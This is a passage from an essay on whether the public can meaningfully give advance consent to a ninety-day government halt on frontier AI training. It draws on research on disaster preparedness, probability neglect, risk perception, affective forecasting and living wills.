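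In *Ready When the Big One Comes*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48 percent to preparedness. People who had lived through a disaster gave no more than anyone else. People gave only about $5 million more after reading that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion.

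Voters may also doubt that preparation works. *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness* (Hartmann 2023) reports an experiment in southern Malawi, where it floods almost every year and people have good reason to think about floods. Participants chose between imaginary candidates with different records. They rewarded relief efforts more than preparedness efforts, but valued the two about equally when they learned that the efforts had succeeded.

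Gailmard and Patty (2019) used a mathematical model in *Preventing Prevention* to show that even fully rational voters might not reward prevention. As Hartmann explains, voters in the model cannot tell whether a politician who spends money on prevention is protecting them or profiting privately. Voters could have similar doubts about a minister who asks for the power to halt AI training, since both a careful minister and a power-hungry one would want it.

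Politicians can also misjudge the public. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor found in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* that the American public was as interested in preparedness as in relief. According to Gilens and colleagues, the same research showed that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief. Some spending happens even when the electoral reward is weak. Rumbach reports in *Hazard mitigation is back, baby* that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) spent an average of about $2 billion a year on reducing hazards from 2015 to 2024, before the amount fell sharply in 2025.

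### What people do for themselves

Homeowners decide for themselves whether to insure against floods, and they bear the loss if they choose badly. If people ignore only the dangers they cannot influence, homeowners should pay attention to flood risk.

Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, tracked flood insurance across most of the United States from 1990 to 2007. In communities hit by a large flood, the number of policies per person rose by 8 percent in the year of the flood and a year later was 9 percent above its level before the flood. The increase then shrank steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer detect it.

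The government sets the price of this insurance and does not raise it for people whose homes have flooded. Most communities also have decades of flood records, so one more flood adds little information about the risk. Gallagher found that this rise and fall fit homeowners who forget old floods or know only about those since they moved in, rather than homeowners who take the full fifty-year record into account. The increase faded faster in growing communities, which have more newcomers. An electorate also changes over time, so some people living under an emergency law would never have had a say in it.

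Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke cite estimates that more than two-thirds of flood-exposed properties in the United States have no flood insurance. Going without insurance may be reasonable, because most premiums are 30 to 40 percent higher than the expected damage, but many people who go without could not easily afford to rebuild.

Household surveys also show limited preparation. In FEMA's *2023 National Household Survey* (2024), 51 percent of American adults believed they were prepared for a disaster, up from 42 percent in 2017. They may be overestimating their preparation, since Grist's *Floods, fires, and false confidence* (2025) reports that more than 70 percent of Americans lack a detailed safety plan. CIR Magazine's *Editor's Comment* cites a British government survey in which nearly half of respondents had taken some steps to prepare, but only 13 percent felt their household was ready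 for a prolonged disruption.

People may pay little attention to preparedness partly because the government says little about it. *Emergency preparedness too expensive, worrying and wasteful* (Influence, 2026) describes a British survey in which 69 percent of people could not recall seeing anything about preparedness in the previous year, though 84 percent thought the government should share information about its emergency plans. Most people had apparently had little chance to read the plans, though those who say they want to see them may not read them if they are published.

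### Why attention rises and fades

In 1972, Anthony Downs described a typical pattern of public concern, which he called the issue-attention cycle. At first, experts worry about a problem that the public ignores. A dramatic event then alarms people, who demand action and expect it to succeed. Next, they discover how much a solution would cost and who would have to pay. Interest declines as people become discouraged or bored and news coverage shifts to another problem. In the last stage, few people think about the problem, but the agencies and laws created at the height of concern often survive.

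If Downs was right, people are most willing to approve an emergency power before they learn its drawbacks. Learning them can change opinion a great deal. In Yankelovich's polls, the Clinton health plan lost about half its support once interviewers raised costs. But Downs was describing a tendency, and some issues, such as the economy, never leave the news for long.

In *The Ostrich Paradox* (2017), Robert Meyer and Howard Kunreuther list six biases that lead people to prepare too little. The table applies them to planning for a halt.

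| Bias | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Myopia | Give too much weight to the near future | Refuse to pay now for staff who may not be needed for years |
| Amnesia | Forget past disasters too quickly | Lose interest a year after an AI accident |
| Optimism | Underestimate the chance of a loss | Assume that developers will catch any dangerous system |
| Inertia | Keep to the current arrangement when unsure | Leave existing law in place because the alternatives are confusing |
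| Simplification | Consider only some of the relevant facts | Debate the ninety days but not who can order the halt |
| Herding | Copy other people | Ignore the plan because nobody else is discussing it |

Disaster research supports some of these biases better than others. The decline in Gallagher's insurance figures looks like amnesia, although population turnover may explain part of it. Bechtel and Mannino found that patient people were more willing to pay for preparedness, which fits myopia. But people who thought a disaster was likely in their own county were not reliably more willing, so optimism may not be the main obstacle. After a disaster, it is easy to find one of the six biases that explains almost any failure to prepare, so the list is more useful as a checklist for planners than as a theory.

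Inattention can also be a reasonable choice, as Downs argued in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), the classic account of rational ignorance. Suppose an AI emergency has a 1 percent chance of happening, and a good decision about the halt would then be worth $10,000 to each citizen. Studying the plan makes a citizen 20 percentage points more likely to vote for the better option, and that vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding a referendum. The expected personal benefit of studying is $0.000002 (0.01 × $10,000 × 0.2 ÷ 10,000,000), which would not justify a second of reading.

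If the citizen also cares about other people, the same expected benefit added up across 300 million people comes to $600, which could justify a day or two of study. But the citizen could spend that time on dozens of other public issues, and answering an opinion poll has no comparable chance of deciding anything. Rational ignorance is therefore a fair excuse for most people.

People who ignore a remote danger can quickly start paying attention when they see a sign of it. More people bought flood insurance within the year of a flood, and Gallagher found that local television carried about three times as many flood stories in affected areas. Gasper and Reeves (2011) found that American voters punished presidents and governors for severe weather damage but responded far more strongly to what those officials did about it. This supports waiting to decide until the danger is clear, if there is time.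 But a capability jump could take only weeks, so the public might still be learning what a halt involved when the government had to order one.

### Asking after a near miss

A near miss, an event that could have become a disaster but did not, can warn people of a risk, and so can a disaster elsewhere. The months after such a warning are an obvious time to seek consent, because people are finally paying attention. In January 2005, experts called the flood risk in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb", but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina devastated New Orleans that August. In November 2006, 64 percent of Californian voters approved $4.1 billion in borrowing for flood control. Support reached 67 percent in Los Angeles County, although most of the money would go elsewhere.

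The vote seems a good example of advance consent, because people approved a specific measure with a stated cost and had more than a year after the hurricane to think about it.

People risk preparing only for the kind of disaster that happened last. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, federal spending on preparing for natural disasters fell to $0.53 per person in the years before the 2004 election, from $1.59 in the previous election cycle. Healy and Malhotra attribute the fall to a shift in focus towards terrorism. Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005. Similarly, if an AI system nearly caused a disastrous cyberattack, the public might approve a danger threshold that covered cyberattacks but not help with biological weapons.

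People may also react without considering how relevant the event is to them. Gallagher found that flood insurance coverage also rose in communities that had not flooded but shared a television market with one that had. The increase was about a third as large as in the flooded communities, and it was the same whether or not the communities had similar flood histories. A warning from one kind of AI system could just as easily create support for halting systems that did not share its fault.

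Some near misses make people less careful. In 2011, Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and Matthew Cronin found in experiments on hurricanes that people who knew of earlier storms that did no harm were less likely to protect themselves. In later work, they found that people became more cautious if the description of a near miss stressed how close the disaster had come. After an AI near miss, a developer could say that the safeguards had worked, and a campaigner could say that luck had saved everyone. Public support for a halt might depend on which account people heard first.

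Concern can fade quickly even where the disaster happened. In late 2006, 30 percent of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and pumps as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of the city's voters ranked flood protection as their top concern. Part of the drop must come from the change in the question, because fewer people will rank something first than in their top two. Some people may also have thought repairs were already under way.

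Gallagher suggests using the brief rise in attention to sell flood insurance that lasts several years or renews automatically, but warns that some people may buy too much after a flood that reveals little about their own risk. A legislature could deal with the same problem by approving the halt power soon after a near miss and letting it lapse after two years unless legislators renewed it. Before the renewal vote, pollsters could ask people about the halt again, describing a different kind of accident and stating the costs. If most people still supported it and could say who would order it and how it would end, their answers would be much better evidence of consent than a vote taken while the near miss was still in the news.

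## How fear and indifference displace probability

A disaster or a near miss makes people notice a danger, but they may still not consider how likely it is, which they must do to judge the ninety-day halt. In the earlier example, a halt that did 10 units of harm was clearly justified because it removed a 5 percent chance of a disaster that would do 1,000. If it removed only a 0.1 percent chance, it would prevent just 1 unit of expected harm, less than it caused. Someone who would approve the halt just as readily in both cases has considered how bad the disaster would be but not whether the halt is worthwhile.

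In *Probability Neglect*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) argues that people with strong emotions focus on the bad outcome and pay too little attention to its likelihood, a tendency he calls probability neglect. He accepts that large differences in probability often matter to people, but thinks that when people are afraid, these differences matter far less than they should.

### Paying to avoid shocks and cancer

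*Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001) asked people to imagine an experiment in which they might receive a painful but harmless electric shock, or might lose $20. Some participants read that the chance was 1 percent and others that it was 99 percent. They said how much they would pay to avoid taking part. The last column of the table shows what people would pay at 1 percent if payments were proportional to probability, calculated from the 99 percent figure.

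| Outcome | Median payment at 99% | Median payment at 1% | Proportional payment at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $18 | $1 | $0.18 |
| Electric shock | $10 | $7 | $0.10 |

People would pay less to avoid a nearly certain shock than to avoid a nearly certain loss of $20. But when the chance of each was 1 percent, they would pay seven times as much to avoid the shock. This can't be simply because they thought the shock was worse. However, the arithmetic is easier for the $20 loss, because a shock has no obvious price.

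Sunstein used a more realistic question, asking 83 law students at the University of Chicago how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was either one in a million or one in 100,000, and half the students read a gruesome description of the cancer. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Zeckhauser and Sunstein, 2009) reports the same experiment with 67 students at Harvard.

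| Students and description | Average payment, one in a million | Average payment, one in 100,000 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, plain | $71 | $194 | 2.7 times |
| Chicago, gruesome | $133 | $241 | 1.8 times |
| Harvard, plain | $59 | $241 | 4.1 times |
| Harvard, gruesome | $212 | $250 | 1.2 times |

Payments proportional to the risk would have risen tenfold in every row. The gruesome description made the increase smaller at both universities, but the difference was statistically significant only at Harvard. The highest answer option was "$800 or more", so a student who would pay $100 to remove the smaller risk could not specify $1,000 for the larger one.

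Zeckhauser and Sunstein also asked Harvard students how much they would want to be paid to accept a real shock after class. Students whose price was low enough would go through with it, so they had a reason to answer honestly. The median price was $50 whether the shock was certain or had a 1 percent chance of happening. The groups had only 12 and 23 students, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference, but it is very unlikely to have missed a hundredfold one.

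These students may have been partly rational. Waiting for a possible shock is unpleasant in itself, and the worry may depend little on the odds. In earlier experiments that Sunstein describes, people's physical arousal before a shock depended on how strong it would be but not on how likely it was. A person who expects to worry as much about a 1 percent chance of a shock as about a certain one has some reason to ask for more than 1 percent of the price.

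People have trouble with small probabilities even when they are calm. Sunstein cites a study in which people would pay the same average price to insure against risks of one in 100,000, one in a million and one in ten million. Few people have experience that would help them tell these risks apart. Even people who are not afraid might therefore give the same answer about a halt at any of these odds.

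### How well the findings hold up

The most prominent attempt to replicate Rottenstreich and Hsee's work failed, though it tested hope rather than fear. In the original experiment, 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. Seventy percent preferred the kiss when they had only a 1 percent chance of getting their choice, compared with 35 percent when they were certain to get it. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated this with 7,218 people and found a small difference in the opposite direction, with 47 percent preferring the kiss at a 1 percent chance and 51 percent when it was certain. The failed replication is a good reason to distrust the kiss result and some reason to be wary of the shock result from the same paper.

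Medicine provides better evidence. In *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014) first asked each participant how much they would pay to avoid various side effects. Suppose someone would pay 20 Swiss francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia. They might then choose between a drug with a 15 percent chance of fever and one with a 10 percent chance of insomnia. The expected loss is 3 francs for the first drug and 2.50 francs for the second, which favours the second. If they ignored the probabilities, they would pick the first, because they consider fever the milder side effect.

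Participants also faced the same choices with the sums of money in place of the side effects, which solved the problem of the shock's missing price. In the first study, of 40 students, a rule that ignores probability best described the choices of 45 percent of them when they chose between drugs and 5 percent when they chose between money losses. In a later study of 96 students, the figures were 76 and 21 percent.

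That later study hid the information behind boxes and recorded which ones people clicked. They looked up probabilities about 4 times per choice with drugs and 5.5 times with money. They evidently still wanted to know the odds of a side effect, even if those odds then influenced their choices less. Pachur and colleagues also found that a model in which people distort probabilities described the drug choices about as well as one in which people ignore probabilities.

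Most of this research uses imaginary outcomes, and the studies that use real ones disagree with each other. In *Money does not stink*, von Helversen, Coppin and Scheibehenne (2020) found that students were less sensitive to probability when they gambled with the risk of smelling old socks, sweat and other unpleasant odours for a minute than when they gambled with equivalent sums of money. But in *A shocking experiment*, Berns, Capra and colleagues (2007) gave 37 people real shocks to the foot and found that they weighed probability much as people do in studies of money. On the typical estimate, they treated a one-in-six chance as though it were about 23 percent and a five-in-six chance as about 70 percent.

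So frightened people still respond to the odds, although strong feelings probably weaken that response. The shock experiment included no probability below one in six and no comparison group gambling with money. It is therefore weak evidence of how people would respond to a one-in-a-thousand chance of an AI disaster.

### What makes a risk feel large

In the late 1970s, the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein began asking people to rate the risks of many activities and technologies, along with qualities such as how new or controllable each one was. This became known as the psychometric approach to risk. In one comparison of thirty hazards, members of the League of Women Voters and a group of students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' ratings closely followed each hazard's annual death toll, and the other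 groups' ratings much less so.

These laypeople expected nuclear power to kill few people in an average year but a great many in a disastrous one. Slovic found that two groups of qualities helped explain how people rated many different hazards. Dread covers hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and unfair to those they harm, and unfamiliarity covers hazards that are new, poorly understood or hard to observe. Dread better predicted how risky people thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. A system that escapes its developer's control would probably rate highly on both.

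Anger can have a similar effect. Zeckhauser and Sunstein describe experiments comparing nuclear waste with radon, a natural radioactive gas that seeps into basements. People reacted the same way to a one-in-100,000 and a one-in-a-million risk from nuclear waste, but the size of the risk made a significant difference for radon. The outrage that nuclear waste provoked raised people's concern about as much as a 4,000-fold increase in the risk would have. Showing people how the risk compared with ordinary ones reduced this effect, but only to the equivalent of about a 2,000-fold increase.

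Feelings about a danger also affect how people judge the benefits of whatever causes it. Efendic (2021), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, replicated an experiment in which people who learned that a technology was riskier also judged it less useful. Someone who reads a frightening account of frontier AI may therefore undervalue the medicines and other products that a halt would delay.

### Treating small risks as zero

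The same public can also ignore a small risk. Sunstein cites a study in which people learned that the chance of being killed on a car trip was 0.00000025, or one in four million. Ninety percent said they would not wear a seat belt. Over 40,000 trips, this risk adds up to about 1 percent. Similarly, a 0.5 percent yearly chance of an AI disaster comes to almost 10 percent over twenty years, even though the yearly figure sounds easy to dismiss.

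Insurance experiments show both reactions. In 1993, Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey reported that people's offers for insurance against unlikely losses had two peaks. In Sunstein's summary, people paid little or nothing when the probability was below a certain level, and far more than the expected loss when it was above that level. For example, a 1 percent chance of losing $1,000 is an expected loss of $10. In a two-peaked group, many people might offer nothing and many others $40, with few offers near $10.

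*Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* describes a similar split in an experiment with large sums of money at stake. Many people would pay nothing for protection, while many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the probability was vague, fewer people offered nothing and the rest offered more. The vague version is closer to the case of the halt, because nobody can give an exact probability for an AI disaster. This result suggests that uncertainty about the odds could increase support for emergency powers.

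*Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) suggested that people refuse to protect themselves against events whose probability falls below some threshold. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, offer a more sympathetic explanation. Finding out the true probability of a rare event takes effort, and a sensible person may decide it isn't worthwhile. This is close to Downs's account of voters who don't study politics.

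Other experiments cast doubt on a general threshold. Ozdemir and Morone (2012) found in *Black Swan Protection* that most people disliked risk but showed no specific threshold. Laury, McInnes and Swarthout (2009) found in *Insurance decisions for low-probability losses* that people bought more insurance against less likely losses than against more likely ones. Some people clearly dismiss small risks, but nobody has found a probability below which everyone does.

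### Ignored one month and demanded the next

Suppose 100 people would each pay either nothing or $100 a year to have a plan for the halt in place. At first only 20 take the danger seriously enough to pay, so the average is $20. Then an AI accident makes the news, and experts raise their estimate of the yearly chance of disaster from 0.4 to 0.5 percent. If payments rose in proportion to the risk, the average would rise to $25. But if the accident makes another 50 people fear a danger they had ignored, the average rises to $70. The government would see public indifference turn into a mandate even though the estimated risk had grown by only a quarter.

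Neither reaction is good evidence of consent. People who treat the risk as zero have no reason to read the plan, and people who are suddenly afraid may not care what it costs. The averages are also misleading, since nobody in the example would pay $20, $25 or $70. Changing one's mind after an accident can be reasonable, because the accident may reveal something new about the danger, but it is a problem when the change is far larger than the new evidence justifies.

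Some of that change may come from overestimating the odds. Sunstein distinguishes probability neglect from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event likely because examples come easily to mind. Correct figures should help a person who wrongly thinks a disaster has a 20 percent chance, but will do much less for someone who would feel the same at any percentage.

One advantage of advance consent is that it is conditional, so people do not have to know how likely an AI system is ever to pass the danger threshold. They need to judge how likely a disaster would be if one did, and that depends on where the threshold lies. The FRONTIER Act sets it at a foreseeable risk of a certain amount of harm, but a "foreseeable risk" could mean one chance in ten or one in ten thousand, so two people could approve the same rule while picturing very different dangers.

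According to Sunstein, discussing an unlikely danger can make people more worried even if most of the discussion is reassuring, and people who hear two conflicting accounts tend to give more weight to the more alarming one. Even a balanced briefing in a deliberative poll could therefore increase fear. Organisers can reduce this problem by using diagrams and placing the risk on a scale beside familiar risks.

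Sunstein also gives advice that works against informed consent. He says a government that wants more concern about a real danger should describe the worst case and avoid statistics, while one that wants less concern may do better to change the subject. Both methods may work, but they do so by drawing people's attention away from the odds. A minister who won support for the halt this way could not claim that people had weighed the danger.

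### Whether dread is a mistake

Slovic and others argue that experts define risk narrowly as expected deaths, while the public also cares about who controls a hazard, whether people accepted it voluntarily, and whether the harm is reversible. They therefore object to the view that ordinary people are simply bad at arithmetic. Slovic argued that each side should respect the other's insights.

Sunstein replied in 2002 that this is partly true, since people reasonably care, for instance, about pain and about dangers that fall mainly on the poor. But he thought much of the disagreement came from inattention to probability. The shock experiments support this, since a 1 percent chance and a 99 percent chance of the same shock do not differ in fairness or control. The nuclear waste experiments support it less well because, as Zeckhauser and Sunstein concede, people may want compensation for an outrage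 regardless of how likely it is to hurt them.

The legal scholar Dan Kahan, with Slovic, Donald Braman and John Gastil, took the objection further in a 2006 review of Sunstein's book *Laws of Fear*. They argued that people's beliefs about danger express their views of a good society. People who distrust commerce and inequality tend to see industrial technologies as dangerous, while those who value markets and individual freedom tend to see them as safe. If so, handing decisions about risk to experts would remove a dispute about values from democratic control.

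In his reply, *Misfearing* (2006), Sunstein accepted that culture influences fear but denied that this makes the fear reliable. People copy the beliefs of those around them and let their moral commitments affect their judgement of facts. He concluded that a democracy should respect people's values without acting on their factual errors. Someone who dislikes AI companies is entitled to vote for strict rules, but their dislike is not evidence that a model is about to cause a disaster.

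Sunstein is right about that, but the argument depends on a reliable probability, and for an AI disaster there may not be one. Sunstein accepted in 2002 that people who cannot assign probabilities might do well to concentrate on the worst case. Even then, they would have to consider the worst case on both sides, including the possibility that a halt lets a more reckless laboratory abroad take the lead.

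If dread does express a value, people may be agreeing to something other than the halt. Suppose a respondent says that no company has the right to impose even a one-in-ten-thousand risk of catastrophe on everyone else. That position is coherent and explains why the odds don't affect the answer. But it supports a permanent restriction on frontier training, not a ninety-day emergency order from an official, and a pollster who recorded only a yes would miss the difference.

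### How bad extinction seems

Indifference to the odds can also be reasonable if the stakes are high enough. Suppose human extinction would do a million units of harm instead of 1,000. Removing even a 0.1 percent chance of it would then prevent 1,000 units of expected harm, a hundred times as much as the halt would cause. Someone would therefore be right to approve the halt at either 5 percent or 0.1 percent.

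Few people seem to reason this way without prompting. In 2019, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber published a study of 2,507 people in Britain and the United States, based on a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the step from near-extinction to extinction was by far the greater loss, because it would also prevent all future generations from existing. In the first experiment, fewer than a quarter of participants given the standard version agreed that this step was worse. Most thought the first 80 percent of deaths made the bigger difference.

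More people agreed with Parfit when the catastrophe sterilised its victims instead of killing them, or when the researchers asked them to think about the long-term consequences. Most agreed when they read that humanity would otherwise have a wonderful future. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people usually focus on the immediate deaths and suffering. Most participants thought extinction would be very bad and that humanity should prevent it, but many had apparently not considered what makes it different from other disasters.

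A person who supports the halt "to prevent human extinction" might therefore support it just as strongly to prevent a much smaller disaster. Pollsters could check by asking randomly chosen groups how long a halt they would accept. Each group would be told that a system had a one-in-ten, one-in-a-thousand or one-in-a-million chance of killing thousands of people or everyone. If people had weighed the danger, the groups told of a more likely or more deadly disaster should generally accept a longer halt. If all the groups chose about the same length, their answers would be little help in deciding when the government should use the power.

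## How well people predict what they will want in an emergency

People can weigh the odds of an AI disaster carefully and still be wrong about what they will want once the emergency arrives. Someone who approves the ninety-day halt in advance may be terrified, short of money or already used to the new situation when the emergency comes. If they have little idea beforehand of what they will want then, their approval is a guess.

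### Calm people predicting frightened ones

The economist George Loewenstein described one common cause of wrong predictions, the hot-cold empathy gap. People in a "cold" state, who are calm, fed and free of pain, underestimate how much fear, hunger or pain would change their choices. People already in such a "hot" state make the opposite mistake and expect to keep wanting what they want now. Psychologists have demonstrated the first error more often than the second.

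In *The Illusion of Courage in Self-Predictions* (2012), Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues offered 61 students $2 each to tell their class a funny story in five days. About half answered straight away. The others first watched a frightening 82-second clip from the film *The Shining*. Five days later the researchers repeated the offer, and anyone who accepted had to perform at once.

| | Agreed five days ahead | Agreed when the moment came |
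|---|---|---|
| Answered before the film | 10 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Answered after the film | 2 of 31 | 0 of 31 |

All six students in the first group who changed their minds backed out. The film had nothing to do with public speaking, so the frightened students probably refused because being afraid gave them a better sense of how stage fright would feel. Angry people usually take more risks, but in a second experiment anger also made people less willing to perform, so fear was not simply making everyone cautious. But the groups were small, and too few frightened students agreed to perform for the experiment to show whether their forecasts were more accurate.

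Five days later, the students who had answered while calm were still more willing to perform than those who had answered while frightened. Van Boven and colleagues suggest that predictions are partly self-fulfilling. If so, people who agreed to a halt in a quiet year might be more willing to accept one later simply because they had agreed.

People who have often been in a state do not reliably predict what they will want when they are in it again. *Exploring the Cold-to-Hot Empathy Gap in Smokers* reports an experiment with 98 smokers, who know craving well. Those who were not craving a cigarette still underestimated how much they would value smoking in a later session when they were craving one.

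Briefly experiencing a feeling can help people predict its effects. *Changing Places* (Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013) describes a study in which people had to buy a mug from its owner on someone else's behalf. They tended to offer too little because they did not foresee how attached the owner would be to the mug. Buyers who had received a mug of their own offered $6.24 on average, compared with $5.36 for the others, and made more money.

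Organisers of a deliberation on the halt could try something similar by running a drill with alarming bulletins and a deadline. But fear makes people less sensitive to probability, so participants might learn how they would react while becoming worse judges of the risk. It would be sensible to record their views before the drill, during it and a week later.

### How long feelings last

In 1998 the psychologists Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and their colleagues published a study of affective forecasting, which means predicting one's own future feelings. They studied university lecturers waiting to hear whether they would get a permanent post. On a seven-point scale, the lecturers expected their happiness over the next few years to average about 5.9 if they succeeded and 3.4 if they failed. Among people who had already been through the decision, those who had succeeded reported an average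 of about 5.2, and those who had failed about 4.7. Failure evidently hurt much less, or for a much shorter time, than the lecturers expected.

Gilbert and Wilson offer two main explanations for why people overestimate how long a setback will upset them. People picture the event and forget everything else that will occupy them, such as friends and other work. They also overlook their own ability to adapt, for example by deciding that a job they wanted was not so good after all. A voter who imagines three months without new AI models may likewise expect to be frustrated the whole time, when most people would probably stop thinking about it within a few weeks.

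Gilbert and Wilson's theory is compatible with Loewenstein's because the two describe different errors. In Loewenstein's theory, people underestimate how strongly a feeling will drive their choices while it lasts, whereas in Gilbert and Wilson's they overestimate how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last. A calm citizen could easily underestimate how strongly fear would affect their choices in the first week of an emergency and overestimate how upset they would be in the tenth.

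In 2012, Linda Levine and colleagues pointed out a serious weakness in the evidence on how well people forecast their feelings. A student who predicts how unhappy a bad grade will make them is thinking about the grade. After the event, however, researchers often ask how the student feels in general, when the student may be thinking about something else. According to *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, Levine's team argued that people predict their feelings about an event accurately and that much of the apparent error comes from this mismatch.

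Wilson and Gilbert replied in 2013 that people also overestimate their feelings in studies where the questions match. They added that asking people how they feel about an event reminds them of it, which produces some of the feeling the researcher then records.

Both kinds of question matter for the halt. A person's general mood shows how well they are living under it, but during an election campaign people would keep asking them how they feel about the halt itself. Later work gives mixed results. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* notes that people in some studies underestimate their feelings or predict them correctly, and *Using emotion to guide decisions* found that people predicted how intense their feelings would be better than how long they would last. These results don't justify dismissing every forecast, but forecasts of how people will feel in the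 third month deserve less trust than those of how bad the first days will be.

### Patients who decide in advance

Doctors have asked people for advance consent more often than anyone else has, and researchers have followed up many of the answers. In a 1990 British study by the cancer specialist Maurice Slevin and colleagues, people said how much benefit would persuade them to accept harsh chemotherapy. Forty-two percent of cancer patients said they would accept it for three more months of life, compared with 10 percent of similar people without cancer, 6 percent of cancer physicians and none of the radiotherapists.

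The study compared different people, and patients who have come to a cancer clinic may be readier than others to accept treatment, but this seems unlikely to explain a fourfold difference. The healthy people may not have understood how much they would come to value three more months, or the patients may have been too desperate to weigh the burdens of treatment, and we can't tell which from the figures.

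In a 1984 study, Jay Christensen-Szalanski followed eighteen women who were taking a natural childbirth class. A month before the birth and in early labour, they generally wanted to avoid anaesthesia. As labour became more painful, their preferences shifted strongly towards pain relief. After the birth, they again preferred to avoid anaesthesia if they had another child.

Reviews of end-of-life care cover far more people but seem to disagree. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) found that more than 70 percent of preferences stayed the same in 17 of 24 studies. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 newer studies of 5,711 patients and found that in ten of those studies at least half the patients changed their preferences.

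Much of this disagreement may come from how changes were counted. Murali and colleagues counted anyone who changed at least once, and the studies they reviewed asked patients between two and seven times. Random error alone would therefore make more patients appear to change in studies that asked more often. The table shows this effect for patients whose wishes never change but who give their preferred answer only 87 percent of the time. That rate would account for the 23 percent of changed answers in Jenke and King's surveys.

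| Number of times asked | Patients who change their answer at least once |
|---|---|
| 2 | 23% |
| 4 | 43% |
| 7 | 62% |

Some of the changes must be real, though, because they went in a consistent direction. In one study, patients who had recently been in hospital tended to switch towards wanting to die at home. In another, patients who misunderstood their chances moved towards more aggressive treatment. Distress seems to cause more random changes, since distressed patients in one study were more likely to switch in either direction.

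Auriemma and colleagues found that preferences were more stable among patients who had planned ahead, which would support the advocates of deliberation if planning caused the stability. But people with firm views may be more likely to plan in the first place. In the later review, four trials tested whether discussing future care between interviews affected how many patients changed their minds, and none found a significant effect.

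Studies disagree on whether people's general aims are more stable than their views on particular measures. Murali and colleagues found no difference, but *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, which followed frail older people for 24 weeks, found that aims were steadier. At least 80 percent of them gave stable ratings to the importance of aims such as being comfortable and staying independent, but only 61 percent did so for extending life. Nearly everyone wants comfort, and wanting it involves no trade-off, whereas a longer life may mean more pain and more time in hospital. Keeping AI under human control is an aim like comfort, while stopping frontier training for ninety days is more like extending life because it involves a trade-off.

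### The case against living wills

A living will is a document in which people state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. Fagerlin and Schneider (2004), in *Enough*, argued that living wills had failed as public policy. They found failures at every step needed for one to work. A person has to write it, know what they will want and express it clearly. The document has to reach whoever makes the decision, and that person has to understand and follow it.

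Only about 18 percent of Americans had a living will. In one study of 201 elderly people, the share who accepted the same treatment ranged from 12 to 30 percent depending on how researchers described it, and 77 percent changed their minds at least once. When Schneider asked people what their living wills said, they usually answered, "It says I don't want to be a vegetable." In another study, researchers checked the hospital charts of 182 patients who had written a living will and found the form in only 16 percent of the charts.

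Relatives asked to predict what a patient would choose were right about 70 percent of the time, and in a randomised trial they did no better after reading the patient's living will. Emergency doctors who had never met the patient did improve, so a living will may help strangers more than people who already have a view of what the patient wants.

A law on training halts would avoid some of these problems, since it is unlikely to be lost, but its drafters would face the same difficulty with wording. Early living wills were too vague to apply, so lawyers and doctors made them more specific, and patients then had to answer more questions than they could understand. The term "foreseeable risk" in the FRONTIER Act could also be criticized as too vague, while a threshold that listed every dangerous capability could be criticized as too detailed for people to understand.

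Fagerlin and Schneider recommend that patients instead name someone to decide for them, because that person will know more when the time comes. In two large American studies, 71 and 78 percent of patients preferred to leave the final decision on resuscitation to their family and doctor. This is good support for electoral delegation, although a patient picks a trusted relative while a voter often gets the other side's candidate. However, *The economics of decision-making in dementia care and related life-limiting illness* reports that substitutes may project their own preferences onto patients and tend to rate patients' quality of life lower than patients do.

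Fagerlin and Schneider can still imagine recommending a living will to a patient whose condition is clear, whose crisis is close, and whose wishes are strong and specific. By that standard, people could give better advance consent to halting a known type of AI system that is already close to the threshold than to halting an unspecified one a decade away.

### Which self should decide

A person's wishes may really change after they record them. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed to enjoy her days, reading mysteries without following the plot and repeatedly painting the same picture. Dworkin imagined that Margo, while still healthy, had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness she developed once she had dementia. If she then caught pneumonia, her doctors would have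 to choose between following the document and treating a patient who seemed content.

Dworkin thought Margo's document should be followed. People want pleasant experiences, but they also have what he called critical interests, which concern whether their life as a whole goes well by their own standards. When Margo was healthy, she could judge what sort of ending fitted her life, but she no longer can. On this view, respecting her autonomy means following the decision she made then.

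The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that this gives too much weight to a person who no longer exists in the same form. Many people take life as it comes and do not plan for it to have a fitting end. When Margo was healthy, she could not know what her life with dementia would be like, and by the time she found it pleasant, she could no longer change her mind. Dresser also raised the possibility that severe dementia leaves so little connection between the earlier and later person that the document is one person's decision about another's life. She concluded that doctors should be guided by the interests of the patient they are treating.

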